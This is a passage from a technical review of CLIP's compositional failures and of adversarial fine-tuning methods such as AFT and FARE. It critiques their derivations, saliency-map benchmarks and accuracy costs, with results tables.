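The argument about negation has a similar gap. The paper concludes that "not $x$" must have the embedding $-t(x)$. "Not a dog" and "not a cat" would then be as similar as "dog" and "cat", although they ought to be more similar. The embedding of "not $x$" could instead point along $n - c\,t(x)$, where $n$ is a direction shared by all negated texts and $c$ is positive. If the concepts' embeddings are at right angles to each other and to $n$, this meets all the paper's conditions for negation.

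The proof therefore rules out binding in a space that simply adds concepts together, but not in every joint space. It remains relevant to CLIP, because the experiments with SpLiCE suggest that CLIP does largely add them. CLIP's scores are also poor in practice:

| Test | Chance | CLIP ViT-B/16 | With a trained scoring network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, CLEVR | 25.0% | 20.2% | 39.9% |
| Binding, Natural Colors | 50.0% | 63.1% | 95.7% |
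| Binding, Visual Genome | 50.0% | 61.8% | 68.1% |
| Spatial relations, WhatsUp | 25.0% | 30.5% | 63.7% |
| Spatial relations, COCO | 50.0% | 48.9% | 72.4% |
| Negation, COCO | 25.0% | 41.5% | 48.6% |

The last column uses the small network described earlier, which scores the similarities between every patch and every word. CLIP stays frozen, so its tokens must contain useful information that comparing two single vectors misses. But part of the gain comes from training the network on captions with deliberate errors, and from the order of the patches, which reveals where things are even if the tokens don't encode position.

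NegCLIP is evidence that geometry isn't the only obstacle. It is a CLIP model fine-tuned with difficult wrong captions. It still compares one image vector with one text vector, but it scored 72.4% on the Visual Genome test, better than the scoring network. CLIP can probably do well in ordinary training without learning binding, because a random batch will seldom contain captions for both a red car with a black ball and a black car with a red ball. The problem here would be too few hard true negatives rather than too many false negatives.

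### Neurons that respond to several features

In the workshop paper *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) look for the cause of binding failures in individual neurons. They first drew Grad-CAM maps for a picture with a red square and a green circle. For the text "a green square", which matched neither object, the map highlighted both.

They then made 500 simple images, each with one to five objects that varied in shape, colour and position. For each of 24,576 neurons in the MLPs of CLIP's ViT-L/14, they took the 30 images that activated it most strongly and counted how often each of 16 features appeared. One neuron in layer 16 responded to circles, squares and pink. They call this superposition, meaning that the same neurons store several concepts.

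These neurons are the outputs of each MLP. Each one is a weighted sum of the MLP's hidden neurons with no activation function applied to it, so there is little reason to expect it to represent a single concept. Rotated neurons in AlexNet don't represent single concepts for the same reason. A neuron here that responds to both circles and squares therefore isn't evidence that the encoder confuses the two.

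To link mixed neurons with errors, they gave each pair of features a superposition score, summed over the 1,000 most selective neurons:

$$S(f_1, f_2) = \sum_i \frac{a^{(i)}_{f_1} + a^{(i)}_{f_2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{16} a^{(i)}_{f_j}}$$

Here $a^{(i)}_f$ is the share of feature $f$ in the counts for neuron $i$. Pairs with higher scores tended to lie closer together in the embedding space and to have more images nearest to the wrong feature's average, though the paper calls the correlation weak.

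The score $S$ doesn't measure what its name suggests, because the shares for each neuron add up to one and $S$ is just the total for one feature plus the total for the other. Two neurons that each respond equally to "red" and "square" therefore give a score of 2, and so do one neuron purely for "red" and another purely for "square". The errors concern single features, not which colour belongs to which shape, so they aren't binding failures. The study documents neurons with several meanings but doesn't show that they cause CLIP's binding failures.

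### No link to false negatives so far

Evidence from attention heads, word lists and sparse features suggests that the encoder represents many concepts, many of them as directions instead of single neurons. Relations between concepts are much harder to recover from the final embedding. None of these studies varied the number of false negatives, so they can't show whether false negatives made the concept structure worse. Gong and colleagues' dissection measures neither false negatives nor smoothness, so it can't confirm their explanation for why the number of concept detectors rose after adversarial fine-tuning.

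The closest comparison comes from Goh and colleagues, who also looked at an earlier version of the model that had learned to predict captions word by word. This training uses no mismatched pairs, so it has no false negatives, yet the features seemed "pretty similar" to those of CLIP. This was an impression from inspecting neurons, without a count, so they could have missed small differences. Still, it suggests that learning from captions matters more for these concepts than the contrastive loss.

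Several methods that reduce false negatives have already produced models that researchers could use to settle the question. They could run Network Dissection on SoftCLIP and on an ordinary CLIP model trained on the same pairs, using Broden's human labels to avoid the circularity. They would also need to compare sparse features or word lists, because a rotation could change the number of detectors without changing the concepts.

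## Adversarial fine-tuning as a test of the smoothness explanation

Gong and colleagues use adversarial fine-tuning (AFT) to make an existing CLIP encoder smoother, without varying either proposed cause, and find that many of its explanations improve. But AFT could reduce roughness whatever had caused it, so this result is better evidence that smoothness matters for explanations than that false negatives caused the roughness.

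### From a worst-case change to a penalty on the gradient

AFT alternates between two steps. It searches for the small change $\delta$ to an image that shifts the encoder's output the most, then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce that shift. Write $u_0$ for the original encoder, which stays frozen, and $u_\theta$ for the copy in training. Let

$$\bar{u}_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[u_\theta(x + \xi)\big], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

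be the copy's average embedding over slightly noisy versions of the image. For a text with embedding $v$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x \max_\delta \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(v^\top \bar{u}_\theta(x+\delta) - v^\top u_0(x)\Big)^2 - h(\delta)\right]$$

where $h$ is a cost that keeps $\delta$ too small for people to notice.

A first-order expansion shows what this does to a saliency map. Let $a = v^\top \bar{u}_\theta(x) - v^\top u_0(x)$ be the drift of the similarity from its original value, and let $g = \nabla_x\, v^\top \bar{u}_\theta(x)$ be the gradient map for the text, averaged over the noise. For a small $\delta$, the squared term is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + a\,g^\top\delta$, so the worst $\delta$ gives

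$$\tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + h^*(a\,g), \qquad h^*(w) = \max_\delta \big(w^\top \delta - h(\delta)\big)$$

The function $h^*$ is the Fenchel conjugate of $h$. The search for the worst change has become a penalty on the gradient, and the choice of $h$ determines which gradients the training favours.

Gong and colleagues want maps with few bright pixels, so they choose a Huber penalty:

$$h^*(w) = \epsilon \sum_p H_\eta(w_p), \qquad H_\eta(w) = \begin{cases} w^2/(2\eta) & \text{if } |w| \le \eta \\ |w| - \eta/2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

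A purely squared penalty favors gradients spread thinly over many pixels. Above the threshold $\eta$, the Huber penalty grows like the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, which removes that advantage. The corresponding penalty on the image change $\delta$, written $h(\delta)$, is $\frac{\eta}{2\epsilon}\|\delta\|^2$ as long as no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$, and infinite otherwise.

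The expansion has a weak point, because the penalty contains the drift $a$. Without noise, $a$ is zero at the start of training and the penalty vanishes. This is one reason for adding the noise. A better approximation keeps the square and replaces only the similarity with its linear approximation. If $\epsilon$ is the only restriction on $\delta$, the worst change then gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|a| + \epsilon\,\|g\|_1\big)^2$$

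This penalises the L1 norm of the gradient map even when $a = 0$, so the main conclusion of the derivation holds.

Gong and colleagues also prove a theorem about their own approximation. If $\delta_1$ is the worst change under the full objective and $\delta_2$ the worst under the first-order version, then

$$\frac{\|\delta_1 - \delta_2\|}{\|\delta_1\|} \le \frac{5}{2\mu\sigma^2}$$

The theorem requires $h$ to be $\mu$-strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as fast as $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\|^2$. It also requires the noise, because averaging over noise limits how quickly the gradient can change. But at the settings used in the experiments, $\epsilon = 4/255$ and $\eta = \sigma = 1/255$, $\mu$ is 1/4 and the right-hand side of the bound is about 650,000, which is too large to be useful. Bringing it below 1 with the same $\mu$ would take noise with a standard deviation above 3.2,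 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The two changes may still be close in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The objective so far needs a caption for every image. Because $v$ has length one, the similarity with any text can shift by no more than the embedding itself moves. Gong and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound that contains no text:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x \max_\delta \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big\|\bar{u}_\theta(x+\delta) - u_0(x)\big\|^2 - h(\delta)\right]$$

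This version needs only images and stabilizes their similarity to all texts at once. It also keeps the tuned encoder close to the original, so CLIP's text encoder and LLaVA can work with it without retraining.

They trained for two epochs on ImageNet. To find each $\delta$, they took ten steps of projected gradient descent, which nudges the pixels in the direction that increases the objective and pulls them back whenever they pass the limit $\epsilon$, usually four grey levels. They replaced the average over noise with a single noisy sample at each step. Tuning a ViT-B/16 took 34 hours on two graphics cards.

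### Saliency maps before and after

The pointing game and the share of a map's brightness that falls on the object both improved for the ViT-B/16:

| Method | Output explained | Pointing game, before | Pointing game, after | Brightness on object, before | Brightness on object, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | Text similarity | 25.77% | 71.15% | 31.32% | 53.98% |
| Grad-CAM | Text similarity | 51.00% | 73.98% | 43.71% | 63.76% |
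| Grad-ECLIP | Text similarity | 86.61% | 87.40% | 60.54% | 62.77% |
| Simple gradient | Linear classifier | 27.75% | 65.79% | 32.62% | 51.20% |
| Grad-CAM | Linear classifier | 33.29% | 33.59% | 36.28% | 37.02% |

The gain for the simple gradient is very large. The penalty contains no information about where objects are, so a sparse map could equally consist of a few bright pixels on the lawn. The remaining gradient falls on the dog instead, which is evidence about the tuned encoder.

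Grad-ECLIP hardly improved after AFT because it could already find the object in most photographs. AFT mainly let simpler methods recover the same information. The simple gradient still marks only a small part of the object after AFT, although its average overlap with the outlined object rose from 2.2% to 4.3%.

Grad-CAM's result for the linear classifier is harder to explain. The encoder was the same as in the text-similarity test, and only the output changed, but the gain fell from 23 points to 0.3. A general improvement in the encoder should have helped in both cases.

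The gain may also be limited to smaller encoders. In a separate comparison with another method, the tuned encoder scored 74.31% with Grad-CAM but only 33.19% with the simple gradient. Gong and colleagues don't name the encoder, but it was probably the ViT-L/14, which they used to compare the accuracy of the same two methods. When they tuned a ViT-L/14 on COCO photographs, its simple gradient scored 28.88%. If chance is around 30%, as the brightness figures suggest, the larger encoder's simple gradient still doesn't reliably find the object, even if it looks tidy.

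### Neurons, deleted pixels and people

The number of concept detectors rises from 42 to 159 in the paper's opening figure. The figure doesn't specify a threshold, and the paper's definition would make every neuron a detector of its best-matching word, so the distribution of match scores is more informative than the count. That distribution moved upwards after adversarial fine-tuning for a ResNet-50, a ViT-B and a ViT-L. The improvement levelled off when the perturbation limit was raised above four grey levels.

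CLIP-Dissect's circularity is less of a problem here than in the comparison with a label-trained network. CLIP-Dissect gets its word scores from a CLIP model, so any bias should favour the original encoder over the fine-tuned one. The better match after AFT is therefore probably real, though it could come from less noisy activations or from a change in how concepts are arranged among the neurons.

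In the remove-and-retrain test, Gong and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked pixels from Imagenette (ten easy ImageNet categories), a set of bird photographs and Caltech-256 (general objects). Accuracy fell faster when the maps came from the tuned encoder, for both the simple gradient and Grad-CAM. Some of the difference could be due to the shape of the deleted areas, because removing connected patches can erase a bird's head that might still be recognisable if the same number of scattered pixels were removed.

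The 20-person study used ten photographs for each encoder, five it had classified correctly and five it had misclassified. People who guessed would have picked the right map 25% of the time.

| Photographs | Original CLIP | After AFT |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 73% | 74% |
| Misclassified | 40% | 65% |

Cleaner maps made no real difference when CLIP was right. The 25-point gain when CLIP was wrong is 1.25 more correct choices per person out of five. With so few photographs, one or two easy ones could account for much of the gain, and adding participants would not fix that problem.

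The effect on LLaVA was smaller still. Gong and colleagues asked it to name the object in 144 photographs and checked whether the highest point of its attention map lay on the object. The score rose from 5.56% (8 photographs) to 7.64% (11 photographs). They point out that high-norm tokens in the background, which AFT doesn't fully remove, strongly affect such scores.

### The price in accuracy, and a close relative

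AFT is very similar to an earlier method, FARE, whose purpose is to protect CLIP from attacks. FARE also trains on the worst small change and keeps the embedding close to the original:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|u_\theta(x+\delta) - u_0(x)\big\|^2$$

The condition under the maximum means that no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$. AFT adds the noise and the quadratic cost in $h$. Setting $\eta$ to zero removes that cost and turns the Huber penalty into a plain L1 penalty. By the derivation above, FARE should also favour sparse gradients, although it was designed for robustness.

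Gong and colleagues measured the accuracy of both methods with a ViT-L/14. The last three columns of the table are averages over 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

| Encoder | Limit in training (grey levels) | ImageNet | Zero-shot average | Attack of 2 grey levels | Attack of 4 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 74.90% | 72.95% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AFT | 1 | 75.92% | 70.11% | 31.30% | 7.12% |
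| FARE | 1 | 75.76% | 70.10% | 32.17% | 7.44% |
| AFT | 2 | 74.60% | 67.06% | 44.12% | 21.46% |
| FARE | 2 | 74.24% | 67.04% | 43.12% | 20.44% |
| AFT | 4 | 70.88% | 60.99% | 46.30% | 33.14% |
| FARE | 4 | 70.40% | 61.16% | 45.89% | 32.38% |

At the weakest setting, average accuracy falls by 2.84 points. One dataset of satellite images, where accuracy falls from 62.65% to 31.61%, accounts for 2.4 of those points. At the strongest setting, the average falls by about 12 points, and most of the datasets are affected. Accuracy on ImageNet falls less, probably because the fine-tuning used its images.

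The large pointing-game gains came from the ViT-B/16 at the strongest setting, and the paper doesn't report how much accuracy that encoder lost. A smaller model may lose more. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) applied FARE to a ViT-B/32 with a limit of four grey levels, and the model's average accuracy over the same 13 datasets fell from 64.0% to 44.7%. At the weakest setting, Gong and colleagues show simple-gradient maps that look much clearer than the original CLIP's, but they give no pointing-game score. The claim that explanations improve greatly for a small loss of accuracy is therefore based on how the maps look.

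Part of the price is avoidable. Khodabandeh and colleagues add a constraint to FARE that limits how far the embedding of an unaltered image may drift:

$$\|u_\theta(x) - u_0(x)\|^2 \le \rho\,\|u_0(x)\|^2$$

A small second network learns how strictly to enforce this for each image. With the same four-level limit, their ViT-B/32 kept an average accuracy of 50.2% instead of 44.7% and was also more robust.

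AFT's special design seems to improve the maps only slightly. In the pointing game, AFT scored 33.19% against FARE's 30.06% with the simple gradient, and 74.31% against 70.05% with Grad-CAM. AFT also had steeper drops in the remove-and-retrain test. These differences could partly be chance, because only one model was trained per method. Most of the benefit probably comes from training on worst-case changes, which both methods do.

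### A penalty that shapes the map

The most obvious objection to using AFT as a test is that it optimises something close to what the test measures. AFT penalises a smoothed version of the simple gradient, so a sparser map after training shows that the optimisation worked, not that people can now follow the network's reasoning.

Two of Gong and colleagues' experiments support this objection. In one, they replaced the Huber penalty with a version that treats pixels in groups, and the maps became more compact and connected. The look of the map therefore depends partly on the choice of penalty, and the more connected maps are not evidence that CLIP itself had become more connected.

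In the other, they fine-tuned a ViT-L/14 on COCO, once with the image-only objective and once with the original objective, which uses captions. The version with captions penalises the gradient of the image-text similarity most directly.

| Measure | Images only | With captions |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, simple gradient | 28.88% | 49.10% |
| Pointing game, Grad-CAM | 60.41% | 58.02% |
| Pointing game, Grad-ECLIP | 86.44% | 87.55% |
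| Average zero-shot accuracy | 57.54% | 48.89% |

Training on the similarity itself raised the simple gradient's score by 20 points, but Grad-CAM's score fell slightly and the encoder's accuracy dropped by almost nine points. If the captions had made the encoder more interpretable in general, the other two methods should have gained more. The simple gradient improved most because the training targeted the derivative that this method uses.

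Gong and colleagues conclude that the original CLIP relies on patterns that are obscure to people, and that the tuned one uses more understandable concepts. If so, AFT has changed how the encoder reaches its answers, and a clean saliency map from the tuned encoder doesn't explain the original. The tuned encoder may still suit someone who wants an interpretable model, but explaining why a deployed CLIP model made a mistake would require a better saliency method.

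### Why a working remedy doesn't identify the cause

AFT may not undo the damage from false negatives, because it trains the encoder to reproduce the original embedding of every image. If false negatives pushed the embeddings of two dog photographs apart, AFT trains the encoder to keep them that far apart. It can make the encoder less sensitive to changes in pixels, but any improvement in how the encoder arranges images would be a side effect.

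AFT also worked on the label-trained ViT-B, and the link between robustness and cleaner saliency maps was known before CLIP or the ViT existed. Gong and colleagues cite studies from 2018 and 2019 that found it in image classifiers. Those classifiers weren't ViTs and weren't trained on captions, so mismatched captions couldn't have affected them. Evidently, image networks often have noisy gradients that robust training can improve, whether or not either of the two proposed causes is present.

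Two medical models provide a rough check on the role of false negatives. MONET is a ViT-L/14 trained on 105,550 skin images and their descriptions, and GLoRIA is a ResNet-50 trained on chest X-rays and reports. AFT made the maps of both sparser, but Gong and colleagues note that it helped vision transformers more than convolutional networks. If false negatives were the main source of roughness, AFT should have helped GLoRIA more, because false negatives are especially common among chest X-rays. This is only weak evidence for the ViT explanation over the false-negative one, since the models differ in many other ways and the comparison is by eye.

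Gong and colleagues have a good reply, because they claimed only that false negatives were part of the problem. A ViT trained on labels could be rough because of its architecture, and CLIP because of both its architecture and its loss. AFT would help in either case. They could also point out that neurons followed concepts more closely after AFT, even though their objective has no term for neurons. Maps from rollout, M2IB and Grad-ECLIP looked cleaner too, although these methods don't simply display the penalised gradient.

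This is convincing evidence that smoothness matters. If false negatives make CLIP's embeddings less smooth, AFT should help CLIP more than it helps a label-trained ViT of the same size. Gong and colleagues show only pictures for the label-trained network, but it would be easy to run the pointing game and CLIP-Dissect on it before and after AFT. A larger gain for CLIP wouldn't be conclusive, because the two networks were trained on different images as well as with different losses. A fairer test would apply AFT to two CLIP models that differ only in how their loss treats false negatives.

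### Robust encoders since 2025

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) come closest to that comparison in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They applied FARE to several CLIP encoders and to DINO, which is trained without negative pairs, and tested whether distances between embeddings matched human judgements of which of two images looks more like a third. The judgements came from the NIGHTS dataset, which uses synthetic images that vary in features such as pose, colour and number of objects, and from BAPPS, which uses distorted patches of photographs.

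| Encoder | NIGHTS, original | NIGHTS, after FARE | BAPPS, original | BAPPS, after FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 90.6% | 68.3% | 74.1% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 90.6% | 68.2% | 74.0% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 90.9% | 71.5% | 74.4% |

FARE, like AFT, trains an encoder to reproduce its old embeddings, and as a side effect the encoder's distances agree better with people's judgments. This gives some support to the idea that smoothing over pixels can improve semantic smoothness. A CLIP encoder tuned with FARE also did best, ahead of the original, on THINGS, a test in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures.

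CLIP gained more than DINO on both tests, as expected if false negatives had made its embeddings less smooth. But DINO scored higher before fine-tuning and all three encoders scored almost the same afterwards, so CLIP may have had more room to improve. DINO also differs from CLIP in its training data and has no text encoder. The convolutional ConvNeXt gained as much as the ViT on BAPPS, so the ViT architecture was probably not the main obstacle there.

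Croce and colleagues also tested interpretability more directly, by feature inversion. They started from a nearly uniform grey image and adjusted its pixels until its embedding matched that of a photograph. With the original ConvNeXt CLIP, the results looked like noise to people, although their CLIP embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with those of the photographs. As an independent check, the same pairs were compared using DINO, and their average similarity was only 0.07. With the FARE version, the reconstructions showed recognisable objects, colours and some lettering, and the average DINO similarity rose to 0.43.

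The original DINO also produced noise. Its reconstructions scored 0.26 with CLIP, compared with 0.52 for those from the robust DINO. Neither false negatives nor the vision transformer is necessary for the problem, since a convolutional CLIP and a DINO vision transformer, which has no false negatives, both produce noise. The experiment can't rule out that each cause is sufficient on its own, but ordinary classifiers with noisy gradients show that a network can have a similar problem without either.

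The original CLIP encoder also seems to retain meaningful concepts despite its noisy gradients. When Croce and colleagues searched for an image that matched a text, the original CLIP produced noise. When they optimised the match over 32 randomly shifted, recoloured or partly covered views of the image at once, it produced meaningful pictures, though the robust encoders still did better. Here too, averaging recovered some of the information obscured in a single gradient, without any change to the encoder.

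*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends adversarial fine-tuning to CLIP's text encoder. It tried to reconstruct 100 COCO captions from their embeddings, and the robust text encoders gave better reconstructions than the originals on all four measures. A text encoder has no image patches, so the benefit of robust training isn't specific to how a ViT processes pictures.

Khodabandeh and colleagues use a weaker measure of interpretability. They had GPT-4 write 150 sentence templates for category names and calculated the average cosine similarity between each photograph and the sentences for its category. Both FARE and their own method raised this average. But the average could also rise because all the image embeddings moved towards the text embeddings, which would raise the similarity with wrong categories just as much. Measuring the gap in similarity between the right category and the others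 would avoid this problem.

Other recent work focuses on accuracy under attack, but some of its results are relevant to explanations. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures of six kinds of animals to lower their similarity with a standard sentence such as "a photo of a platypus". The similarity with that sentence always fell, but the similarity with richer descriptions of the animals fell in only 64.8% of cases. Since such an attack follows the gradient, this result suggests that the gradient for a single sentence depends partly on its wording. Averaging gradient maps over several descriptions might therefore remove some of the noise.

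Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, give a measure of how non-smooth CLIP's embeddings are. They slightly altered 10,000 ImageNet photographs to push each embedding as far as possible from its original position. The altered and original embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.271, compared with about 0.47 between two typical photographs in Levi and Gilboa's ViT-B/32. The encoders may differ, but a barely visible change seems able to make a photograph's embedding less similar to the original than an unrelated photograph's embedding would typically be.

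CLIP's embedding is therefore rough in the sense that matters for gradients, as Gong and colleagues assume. DINO's may not be much smoother. When Croce and colleagues attacked the original encoders on NIGHTS with changes of up to four grey levels, CLIP's accuracy fell to 0.0% and DINO's to 1.1%. This attack is too strong to show which is rougher. Repeating the test with changes of a fraction of a grey level would show whether CLIP is rougher than DINO, which was trained without negative pairs.
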